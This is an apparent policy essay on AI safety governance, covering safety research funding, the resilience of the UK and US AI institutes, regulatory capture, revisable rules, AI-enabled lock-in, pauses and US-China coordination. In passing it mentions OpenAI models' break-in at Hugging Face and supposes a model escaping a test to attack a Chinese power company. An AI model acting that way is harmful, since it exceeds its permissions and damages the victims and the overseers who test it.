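Tax credits leave the choice of project to the company, which has an incentive to relabel its other research as safety. If a developer relabelled $500 million of spending, a 30% credit would cost the public $150 million and buy no extra safety. The labels would be hard to check. Anthropic, for example, manages its computing power as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual task, according to Gan. Tax credits may suit broader aims better. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) reports that Acemoglu would use them, along with research subsidies, to favour AI that helps workers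 over AI that replaces them.

Paying developers to be safer has other drawbacks. Tsoy finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public money, whereas audits and fines raise safety but lower profits. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a game model in which subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can make things worse.

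### Who funds safety research now?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, Griffin (2026) reports that there were more than 800 applications, which means about one in 13 succeeded. The grants are too recent to judge by their results.

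The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* shows that the institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026. The institute now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Intermittent funding is a weak incentive for scientists choosing a field. About a fifth of the fund's money came from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

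When the UK government launched the project, it said that a lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and that solving alignment would remove it. That is a good reason to fund alignment research if the research succeeds, but if it only partly succeeds, greater trust could lead into the dangerous valley.

The closest thing to a clean-energy programme for AI is *Safeguarded AI*, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research. The programme has £59 million for tools that describe mathematically what a system should do and check proofs that it does so. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical work, as Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*.

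ARIA offered £18 million for one team to lead the machine learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It later cancelled that part in what it called a "strategic pivot". The programme is now expanding its mathematical tools, which ARIA expects to apply first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is good for a funder to be willing to stop a project, but this decision leaves it unclear whether a verified design could compete with ordinary models.

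The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has far more money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI's risks. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, and he doesn't say how much will go to each. The foundation expects to spend over $1 billion across its programmes in the next year and $25 billion eventually, but that larger sum also covers research on diseases. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) say in *Public Data for Health* that it has already announced more than $125 million for health data.

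Philanthropic money also depends on the AI industry. Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding will come after AI companies list on the stock market. Donors who hold AI shares can give more when the industry is booming, but they also have more to lose from research that justifies slowing it down.

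All these programmes are small beside the developers' own budgets. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so the Alignment Project's £27 million would have covered well under a day of that spending. Anthropic estimates, based on one week of rough labels, that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to alignment, to be used over four years. A group of prominent researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

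Gan also asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In his model, capability research is the better source if it uses more than 64% of a developer's computing power, because a further cut then delays progress relatively little. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that capability research is the better source. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

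## How can a safety institution last and still correct its own mistakes?

Grants, audits and liability rules can take years to change an industry, so the institutions behind them have to outlast governments that dislike them. But protecting an institution from hostile governments also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If a minister can correct a badly written definition with a signature, the next minister can close the institution the same way. Requiring a large majority in the legislature for every change makes the institution much safer, but it also makes the definition much harder to correct.

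### A change of government

The British and American AI safety institutes are easy to change because neither has its own statute. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It gained a team on criminal misuse and dropped its focus on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported an objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, that the new focus could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

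The institute did keep testing frontier models. It is only a directorate of a government department, but it has outlasted the Conservative government that founded it and survived a change of prime minister under Labour. Its usefulness probably helped. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by American ones.

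The American institute has had a harder time. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Much stayed the same, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) shows. CAISI remained inside the national standards agency, made voluntary testing agreements with developers and tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* credits this continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

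The worst damage came later, without any formal change of mission. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor resigned after three months. The administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and the British institute still released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, as Khanna (2026) noted in a letter asking Lutnick to explain the changes.

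By October CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings. The centre still has skilled testers, but much of their work no longer reaches the public, and no developer has to act on it.

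The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has stronger protection. Congress created it by law in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. In 2025 House Republicans tried to close it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Their measure was part of a large budget bill that passed the House 215 to 214, as TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) recounts.

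Most American laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a determined minority, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps measures that are mainly about policy out of such bills. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the board was one of these measures, so it would need 60 votes. Republicans had 53 seats, and CFO Brew (2025) described it as highly unlikely that they could find seven more votes. The board's chair, former members and foreign audit regulators had defended it, but the House vote suggests that the procedure mattered more than their arguments.

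The PCAOB survived, but its policies have changed considerably. The SEC appoints the board's members and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, can dismiss them at will. Under a new chair, the board plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). It has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It still punishes bad auditors, and in November 2026 it set up five new enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

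An AI safety institution therefore needs two kinds of protection, one for its legal powers and one for the people who use them. If a board has five members who cannot be dismissed without cause, and one seat comes up each year, a new government needs about three years to appoint a majority. If it can dismiss members at will, it can replace them all at once. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would write CAISI into law, which would protect its existence but not necessarily its director. (It would also give the centre yet another name.)

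A foreign government can weaken an institution too. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute had no legal right to the models, so it could only wait. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

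### Yearly budgets

Congress can effectively end an institution by refusing to fund it. It gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, and a federal loan brought the year's total to about $15 million. The British institute had almost six times as much, Transformer reports. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to approve the money every year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

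The audit board avoids this vote by collecting fees from public companies. But Congress can still cut separate funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and The Trusted Professional reported that the parliamentarian blocked a proposed cap on that money in June 2025. Congress then passed a different version that nearly halved the existing limit. The Byrd rule keeps policy out of budget bills, so it protects an institution's duties much better than its income.

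For AI, a fee set by law and paid by every frontier developer would probably work better than a yearly grant, but it would also remove one of the legislature's easiest ways to restrain a bad regulator. If the fee expired after a fixed term, perhaps six years, the institution would have time to plan and lawmakers would still have to review the fee.

### Losing staff to industry

Developers can pay specialists far more than governments can, and an institution with high turnover among its specialists ends up depending on the developers' explanations. If a new tester takes six months to become useful and testers stay for two years on average, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time, compared with an eighth if they stay for four years.

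Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has attracted top technical staff despite lower salaries. Access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy presumably help attract them, and an institution that loses these may find it harder to recruit. Burns's removal could also discourage other people with industry experience, who are often the best qualified.

Written methods and shared software help an institution's work last because they remain when people leave. The British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators do. If a future government closed the institute, testers elsewhere could keep using the software.

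### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation, because an industry cares more about the rules than anyone else does. Suppose weakening a rule saves six developers $100 million each and costs 300 million people $3 each. The public loses $900 million and the companies gain $600 million. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone has enough at stake to contact a politician.

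Companies can capture a safety institution without bribery if its officials hear from them every day and almost never from the public. In August 2026 the White House planned to show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to the participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders can't argue for changes to rules they can't read, though there may be security reasons for hiding the details of some tests. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned of abuse and cronyism and wanted Congress to write the framework instead.

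Industry support can also help an institution survive. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and MacKenzie lists industry groups among the reasons it survived in 2025. An institution that depends on industry support has a reason to avoid conflict with industry, so it is safer with several kinds of supporters. One way to gain them is to pay someone to represent the public inside the institution. The audit board had an Office of the Investor Advocate for this purpose, but planned to close it in 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

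It is often hard to tell whether a rule change corrects a mistake or shows that industry has captured the regulator. The audit board's proposal to drop outside experts might remove a costly rule that achieved little, or it might be a favour to the largest firms. The rule book would look the same in either case, so outsiders can judge only if the regulator publishes its evidence and says who asked for the change. The board did hold its first public comment period on its agenda in 2026, and revised the agenda afterwards (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

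### Acting before the evidence arrives

An institution can be honest and well funded and still make the wrong rule, especially for a new technology. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is too widespread to change easily. Around 1930, CFCs seemed a great improvement on toxic refrigerants. Chemists realised only in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then refrigerators and spray cans around the world contained them.

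Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy between acting too early and waiting too long. Developers can usually change software on their own servers, but published weights, businesses built around a model and long contracts for computing power are much harder to undo. AI's abilities can also improve suddenly, leaving little time between the first good evidence and serious harm. Regulators also learn little by waiting unless developers have to share what they know.

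A reversible rule can make early action worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If so, the harm without a rule is $8 billion a year. Everyone learns the truth after three years. A rule made now would prevent all the harm, but a rule made in three years would prevent only half, because the technology would have spread. Over 20 years, the costs are:

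| Policy | If the danger is real | If it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Wait three years, then decide | $109 billion | Nothing | $10.9 billion |
| Rule now, repealed after three years if unnecessary | $20 billion | $3 billion | $4.7 billion |

The last policy is by far the cheapest, as long as someone actually repeals the unnecessary rule. If the chance of repeal is below about 60%, waiting is better. But if repeal is easy, lobbyists may also get rid of a rule that is needed. If they have a 30% chance of doing so when the danger is real, the expected cost rises from $4.7 billion to $8.3 billion.

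### Five ways to revise a rule

Lawmakers can build correction into a rule in several ways. All of them give up some certainty, and all give lobbyists an opening somewhere.

| Method | What developers can count on | When lobbyists have most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The rule stays until someone changes it | At each review, and when lawmakers act on it |
| Expiry date | The rule lasts until the date, and perhaps no longer | Before each renewal, which opponents need only block |
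| Tightening after a stated event | They know the stricter rule in advance, but not when it will start | When lawmakers define the event and officials decide whether it has happened |
| Delegated technical standards | The aim is stable, but the details can change quickly | All the time, in technical meetings that few outsiders attend |
| Incident investigation | Little, because nobody can schedule an accident | After the findings, when the regulator decides what to do |

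A scheduled review is the mildest way to build correction into a law. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The law therefore cannot lapse by accident, though the legislature can ignore good advice indefinitely.

Expiry dates force a decision, but they can end a rule that almost everyone supports. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. One senator's objection stopped the Senate from renewing it in time, and the government lost its power to inspect more than 3,000 high-risk sites. Safety rules usually work better if the date applies to a particular threshold rather than to the whole rule, and the old threshold stays in force until officials replace it.

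A rule that tightens after a stated event seems to suit the evidence dilemma well. For example, lawmakers could require outside approval for new models once AI can carry out AI research without people, and developers would have time to prepare. But an evaluator and a developer can disagree about whether the event has occurred, as METR's review of Anthropic shows. A body with no stake should therefore decide, and the event should be something that outsiders can check. Lawmakers should also say what would relax the rule again, so that it can be corrected if it is too strict as well as if it is too lax.

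Delegating technical details to experts makes rules faster to update, because changes don't need a new law. The European Commission can alter the AI Act's computing threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or member governments object within three months. The main risk is that frontier developers will capture the process, since they have the most experts and can afford to send them to every meeting. Publishing drafts and paying independent specialists to attend would help reduce this risk.

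Investigations turn up evidence that nobody thought to ask for. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the model for Watney's proposed AI investigator, cannot make rules, so airlines gain less by lobbying it than by lobbying the aviation regulator. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions in a suit for damages. But investigations happen after the event, so for catastrophic risk an AI investigator would have to concentrate on near misses.

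These methods work best together. An agency could adjust its tests as the technology changes, investigators could tell it what the tests had missed, and the legislature could review the agency's powers every few years. Developers would be less certain about the tests but would still know who could change them and how.

### Could AI make an institution permanent?

So far, no institution has been able to protect itself from change forever. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an institution could pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

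The first of the argument's three steps is that the institution could preserve its aims exactly. Later readers may interpret written laws differently, but an institution could store whole AI minds that understood its original aims and ask them to judge new cases. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents.

Second, AI systems could do all the institution's work. Human employees have their own ambitions, whereas the institution's designers could test AI systems in thousands of simulated situations. If some systems changed their aims with experience, the institution could reset them, consult unused copies of the originals or take a majority vote. If 11 systems each had an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the chance of a majority being wrong would be about 1 in 3,400, but the vote wouldn't help if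 all 11 shared the same flaw.

Third, an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could watch for people building weapons or rival institutions, and keep enough copies of itself to recover from natural disasters. Only something like a more powerful alien civilisation or the eventual exhaustion of usable resources would end it.

The assumptions are very strong. Someone would have to learn how to align AI systems reliably, and nobody yet knows how. Most of the world's powers would have to set up the institution together and let it defend itself. The paper claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and accepts that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not later change. It also acknowledges that AI systems that kept thinking about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, wherever they started.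 In that case, an institution could keep its original aims only by banning some kinds of thought.

The second step is probably the weakest, because AI systems keep meeting new situations and a shared misunderstanding might show up only after centuries. The paper's answer is that a cautious institution could avoid situations it didn't understand, or even halt technological progress. That might well keep it stable, but few people would want to live under it. An institution could also do great harm in far less than a million years, for example if nobody could change a wrong definition for a century.

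The four threats to a safety institution can also help correct its mistakes. Budget cuts, elections and staff resignations can destroy a good institution, but people also use them to get rid of a bad one. Even lobbyists sometimes alert a regulator to a foolish rule. An institution run by AI systems that never resign, and that controls its own money and force, would be free of all these pressures, so nobody outside could correct it.

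That is a strong reason not to give any safety body permanent power, however good its aims. But a weak body might fail to prevent human extinction, which the paper also counts as lock-in because it closes off every other future. The best compromise is probably to give an institution strong powers for short periods. The FRONTIER Act's temporary suspension orders are a modest example. AI systems that help enforce such orders should answer to whoever lawfully holds office, so that voters can still change what the systems do. Voters could elect a government that removes a limit everyone needed, and no design can prevent that without taking the choice away from them.

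## What if a developer or a country stays outside the rules?

Voters decide which safety rules apply in their own country, but not in other countries. A developer may move abroad, a rival government may refuse to join an agreement, and people around the world may already have copies of a model's weights. A rule that covers none of these cases can still reduce the danger, but it can also push dangerous work to places with weaker oversight.

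Suppose a country's rule stops some dangerous work, a share L of that work restarts abroad, and the work is k times as dangerous there. The rule reduces the total danger if

L × k < 1

If 30% of the work moves outside the rules, it would have to become more than 3.3 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If 80% moves, 1.25 times is enough. Economists worry about the same problem with carbon taxes, and most of their models estimate that 5% to 30% of the emissions cut in one place reappear elsewhere. There is no good estimate of the share that would move for frontier AI.

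The formula does not account for how competitors react. In Gan's race model, one lab that nearly stops its capability research reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

### A developer that moves

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that developers can generally get round a local ban by moving. A company can also train its model in a rented foreign data centre without moving its staff.

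A developer can threaten to leave Europe more easily than it can leave, because it would lose many customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, and within days he said the company had no plans to go.

A rule is harder to escape if it applies where a developer sells its model rather than where it trains the model. Shipping regulators faced a similar problem decades ago, when owners registered their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, which had looser requirements. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones, wherever they were registered. The EU's AI Act similarly covers models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based.

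Making compliance a condition of sale works only for large markets. If complying would cost a developer 10% of its worldwide revenue, it will comply to keep a market that brings in 25%, but abandon one that brings in 5%. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there. A sales rule also doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

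### Models nobody can recall

People who download a model's weights can escape a rule without moving anywhere. If 100,000 people each had a copy and 99.9% obeyed an order to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and anyone with one could make more.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even its own government can't control what happens to the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 avoided topics that the Chinese government censors, but within a month the American company Perplexity had released a version retrained to discuss them. Many people would welcome that change, but somebody could remove a safeguard against helping with weapons in much the same way.

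Rules on closed models can still give defenders time to prepare. If openly released models reach a dangerous ability nine months after the best closed ones, software companies have nine months to find and repair the flaws that attackers would use. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human body the way companies fix software.

Limits on computing power don't help much once a model's weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Limits could stop someone from running a million copies, but a person seeking help with a pathogen needs only one. The key decision is whether to publish the weights, so governments would have to agree on a test that models must pass first. The drawback is that such a test could block some open models, which let outside researchers study the technology and keep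 a few companies from controlling it.

### A rival that might hold back

Governments often assume that restraint is pointless because a rival will race whatever they do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this may be too pessimistic. In the earlier example of three developers competing for a prize, each did better by going fast even if the others went slowly, but a country that takes the risk of extinction seriously may face different incentives.

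In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if the rival does there is a 60% chance. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. To turn this into a decision, suppose a government values a surviving world that it leads at 100, one that the rival leads at 50 and one where neither dominates at 75. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to come first. (These values are invented.)

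| Your country | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Rushes | 50 | 35 |

Your country does better to rush if the rival rushes, and to hold back if the rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they don't trust each other. With these values, holding back is the better choice if there is more than about a 46% chance that the rival will hold back too. Inspections could raise the chance above that level even if they caught only some cheating.

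Carlsmith warns that expecting betrayal can help cause it, but he admits that a government that thinks the danger is low may rush AI development even if its rival is cautious. Suppose it puts the chance of extinction at 5% if it rushes and 2% if nobody does. Against a cautious rival, its expected payoff is 95 if it rushes and 73.5 if it holds back too. Inspections showing that the rival is cautious wouldn't change that government's mind, though evidence about the risk might.

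### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith wants countries to build the ability to restrain AI development before they know whether they will need it. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers may not have enough. He says that opponents who admit developers could run out of time, but reject any restraint, are in effect planning for humanity to die if that happens.

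Carlsmith doesn't think delay is always worthwhile. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, and delay would postpone those benefits. He puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. By this rough accounting, a year's delay that cuts the risk from AI by a full percentage point is worthwhile whether or not future generations count. If the delay cuts the risk by only half a point, it is worthwhile for the sake of future generations, but not if only people alive today count. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily be worthwhile by this standard. He criticises campaigners who would continue a pause until someone had formal proof of safety.

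The hard part is making a pause work. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leaders stopped and a secret project kept improving its methods at the old rate, it would catch up after:

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
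|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

A pause would probably slow these improvements, because researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments, but AI that does its own research could speed the improvements up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling computing power could be reasonably confident of maintaining restraint for a few years, and perhaps a good deal longer, but that decades would be very difficult. The surveillance needed to find every hidden research project would itself be frightening.

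He concedes several other drawbacks. Concentration of power worries him most, especially if one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military superiority to enforce the limits. Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states that use the pause to catch up. A badly run pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Better chips and methods might also build up during the pause and come into use all at once when it ended.

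These drawbacks apply mostly to an international pause. A government can regulate its own companies without building AI itself, as aviation regulators certify planes without making them. A developer with a long lead can also use part of it to work on safety, which requires no new authority over anyone. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint at every level but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up on alignment and campaign only for a ban.

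### Does restraint just help rivals?

One argument against slowing AI is that only careful people listen to calls for caution. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarises a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most responsible companies. More reckless developers would then reach powerful AI first, and their values and competence would decide what happened next.

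Grace replies that countries often give up valuable technologies without a treaty. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or genetically modify babies, although either might give a country an advantage. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

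Her examples show that restraint is normal, but most are a weak guide to AI. A cloned human would bring a country little profit or military power for decades, whereas a better AI model can bring both within months. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and restraint with them has been only partial, since nine countries now have them.

How much a pause helps rivals depends on where their progress comes from. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and pauses for six. Rivals that make every advance themselves will gain six months. If half of their progress comes from copying the leader, they will gain only about three. The leader is still ahead in both cases, so the objection that rivals will catch up is much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

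Racing ahead can also be dangerous for the leader. Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that if American AI looks threatening enough, a nuclear-armed or otherwise powerful adversary might take extreme action to stop it, even if the feared advantage is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other states. This is hard to show convincingly, because a defensive system may look much like an offensive one from abroad.

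### Five international designs

Proposals for international oversight range from sharing test methods to banning some kinds of AI. Those that could do more to restrain a rival would also require it to give up more if it joined.

| Design | What it would inspect | What a state gives up | What happens on a breach | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Models that developers provide | Some control over its test methods | Nothing | Exists |
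| Common standards | Companies' procedures and records | Some freedom to write its own rules | A company loses its certificate, or access to markets that require one | Exist for management, not for dangerous abilities |
| Inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Secrecy about its computing sites | A report to other governments, which may impose sanctions | Proposed |
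| Shared research centre | Its own work, with members' staff present | Money, and sole control of the best models | Loss of access | Proposed for frontier AI |
| Treaty with verification | Compliance with agreed limits | The right to exceed them | Sanctions, and possibly sabotage or force | Proposed for frontier AI |

Nine countries and the EU formed the network of testing institutes in 2024. By mid-2025 its members had run three rounds of joint tests, the last on AI agents. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. Member governments can still withhold models from one another, as the White House did when it asked developers not to share new models with the British institute.

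The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts the following February, over American objections. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on AI every year without telling governments what to do, and its first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has no right to test a model or enter a laboratory. It may still be useful if it gives Chinese and American officials an account of the risks that neither government wrote.

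Common standards are further along, but they mostly cover paperwork. A company can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, by showing that it has a sound system for managing AI, but the certificate doesn't mean that any of the company's models is safe.

An AI inspectorate could count chips and compare the total with what a country has declared, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Aguirre would ban any system that used more than 10²⁷ operations in total or ran faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. He says monitors could check compliance from chip usage data without seeing the model or its training data. But at the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, the limit on total operations would have to fall tenfold about every 27 months to keep the same abilities out of reach.

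Inspectors also can't learn from counting chips whether a particular model is safe enough to build. Carlsmith points out that they would need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge that. A national regulator can hire neutral staff to read them, but the United States would assume that anything it showed an international body with Chinese staff would reach Beijing, and China would assume the same about American staff and Washington. Any secret project could then use what leaked to catch up sooner. An inspectorate is therefore much better suited to enforcing a fixed limit than to deciding when a country may safely go beyond it.

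A shared research centre would avoid this problem because its members would have no secrets from one another. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. But CERN's members never had to give up a military advantage to join, and a single centre with the world's best AI would be the concentration of power that Carlsmith fears.

A treaty could combine limits with inspections, but it would still need a way to deal with a country that cheats or leaves. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's declarations, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation, but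 other governments weren't willing to do what it would have taken to stop the programme. Carlsmith mentions the unusual remedy of building approved data centres in places where other countries could easily destroy them if the agreement collapsed.

### What China and the United States have agreed

In November 2026 Donald Trump rejected global rules for AI, although American writers usually treat China as the country likely to stay outside them. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed international regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's agenda for 2026 includes plans for AI legislation, safety standards and export controls.

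Speeches in favor of international rules are weak evidence that a government will follow them, and a government can support such rules partly because it expects them to slow the leader in AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. These countries could help spread safety rules or form a rival bloc with different ones.

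The Chinese and U.S. governments have at least started talking about AI. They agreed in May to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026) and held the first one in September during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

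If an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call over a US-China warning channel could stop Beijing from retaliating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported just before the Shenzhen summit that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Without an agreed threshold, each side can decide that its own embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report.

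BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to establish basic safety limits. That would be a bigger step than a hotline, but a news aggregator's summary is weak evidence for it.

The talks may be useful even without an agreement. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably learn something too. In the stag hunt, each side needs to believe only that there is about an even chance the other will hold back, and regular contact between technical staff is one of the few ways to build that belief before anyone accepts inspections.

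### Pressure through chips and markets

If talking fails, countries inside an agreement can make it expensive to stay outside. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund later helped poorer members replace the chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which helped. But a country that gave up the most powerful AI might have nothing equally good to replace it.

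Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent for AI. A few companies dominate their production, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines TSMC uses. Aguirre says chips could also enforce rules themselves, by reporting their location, connecting only to approved chips, or shutting down unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. A coalition that controlled the supply could sell such chips only to countries that accepted inspections.

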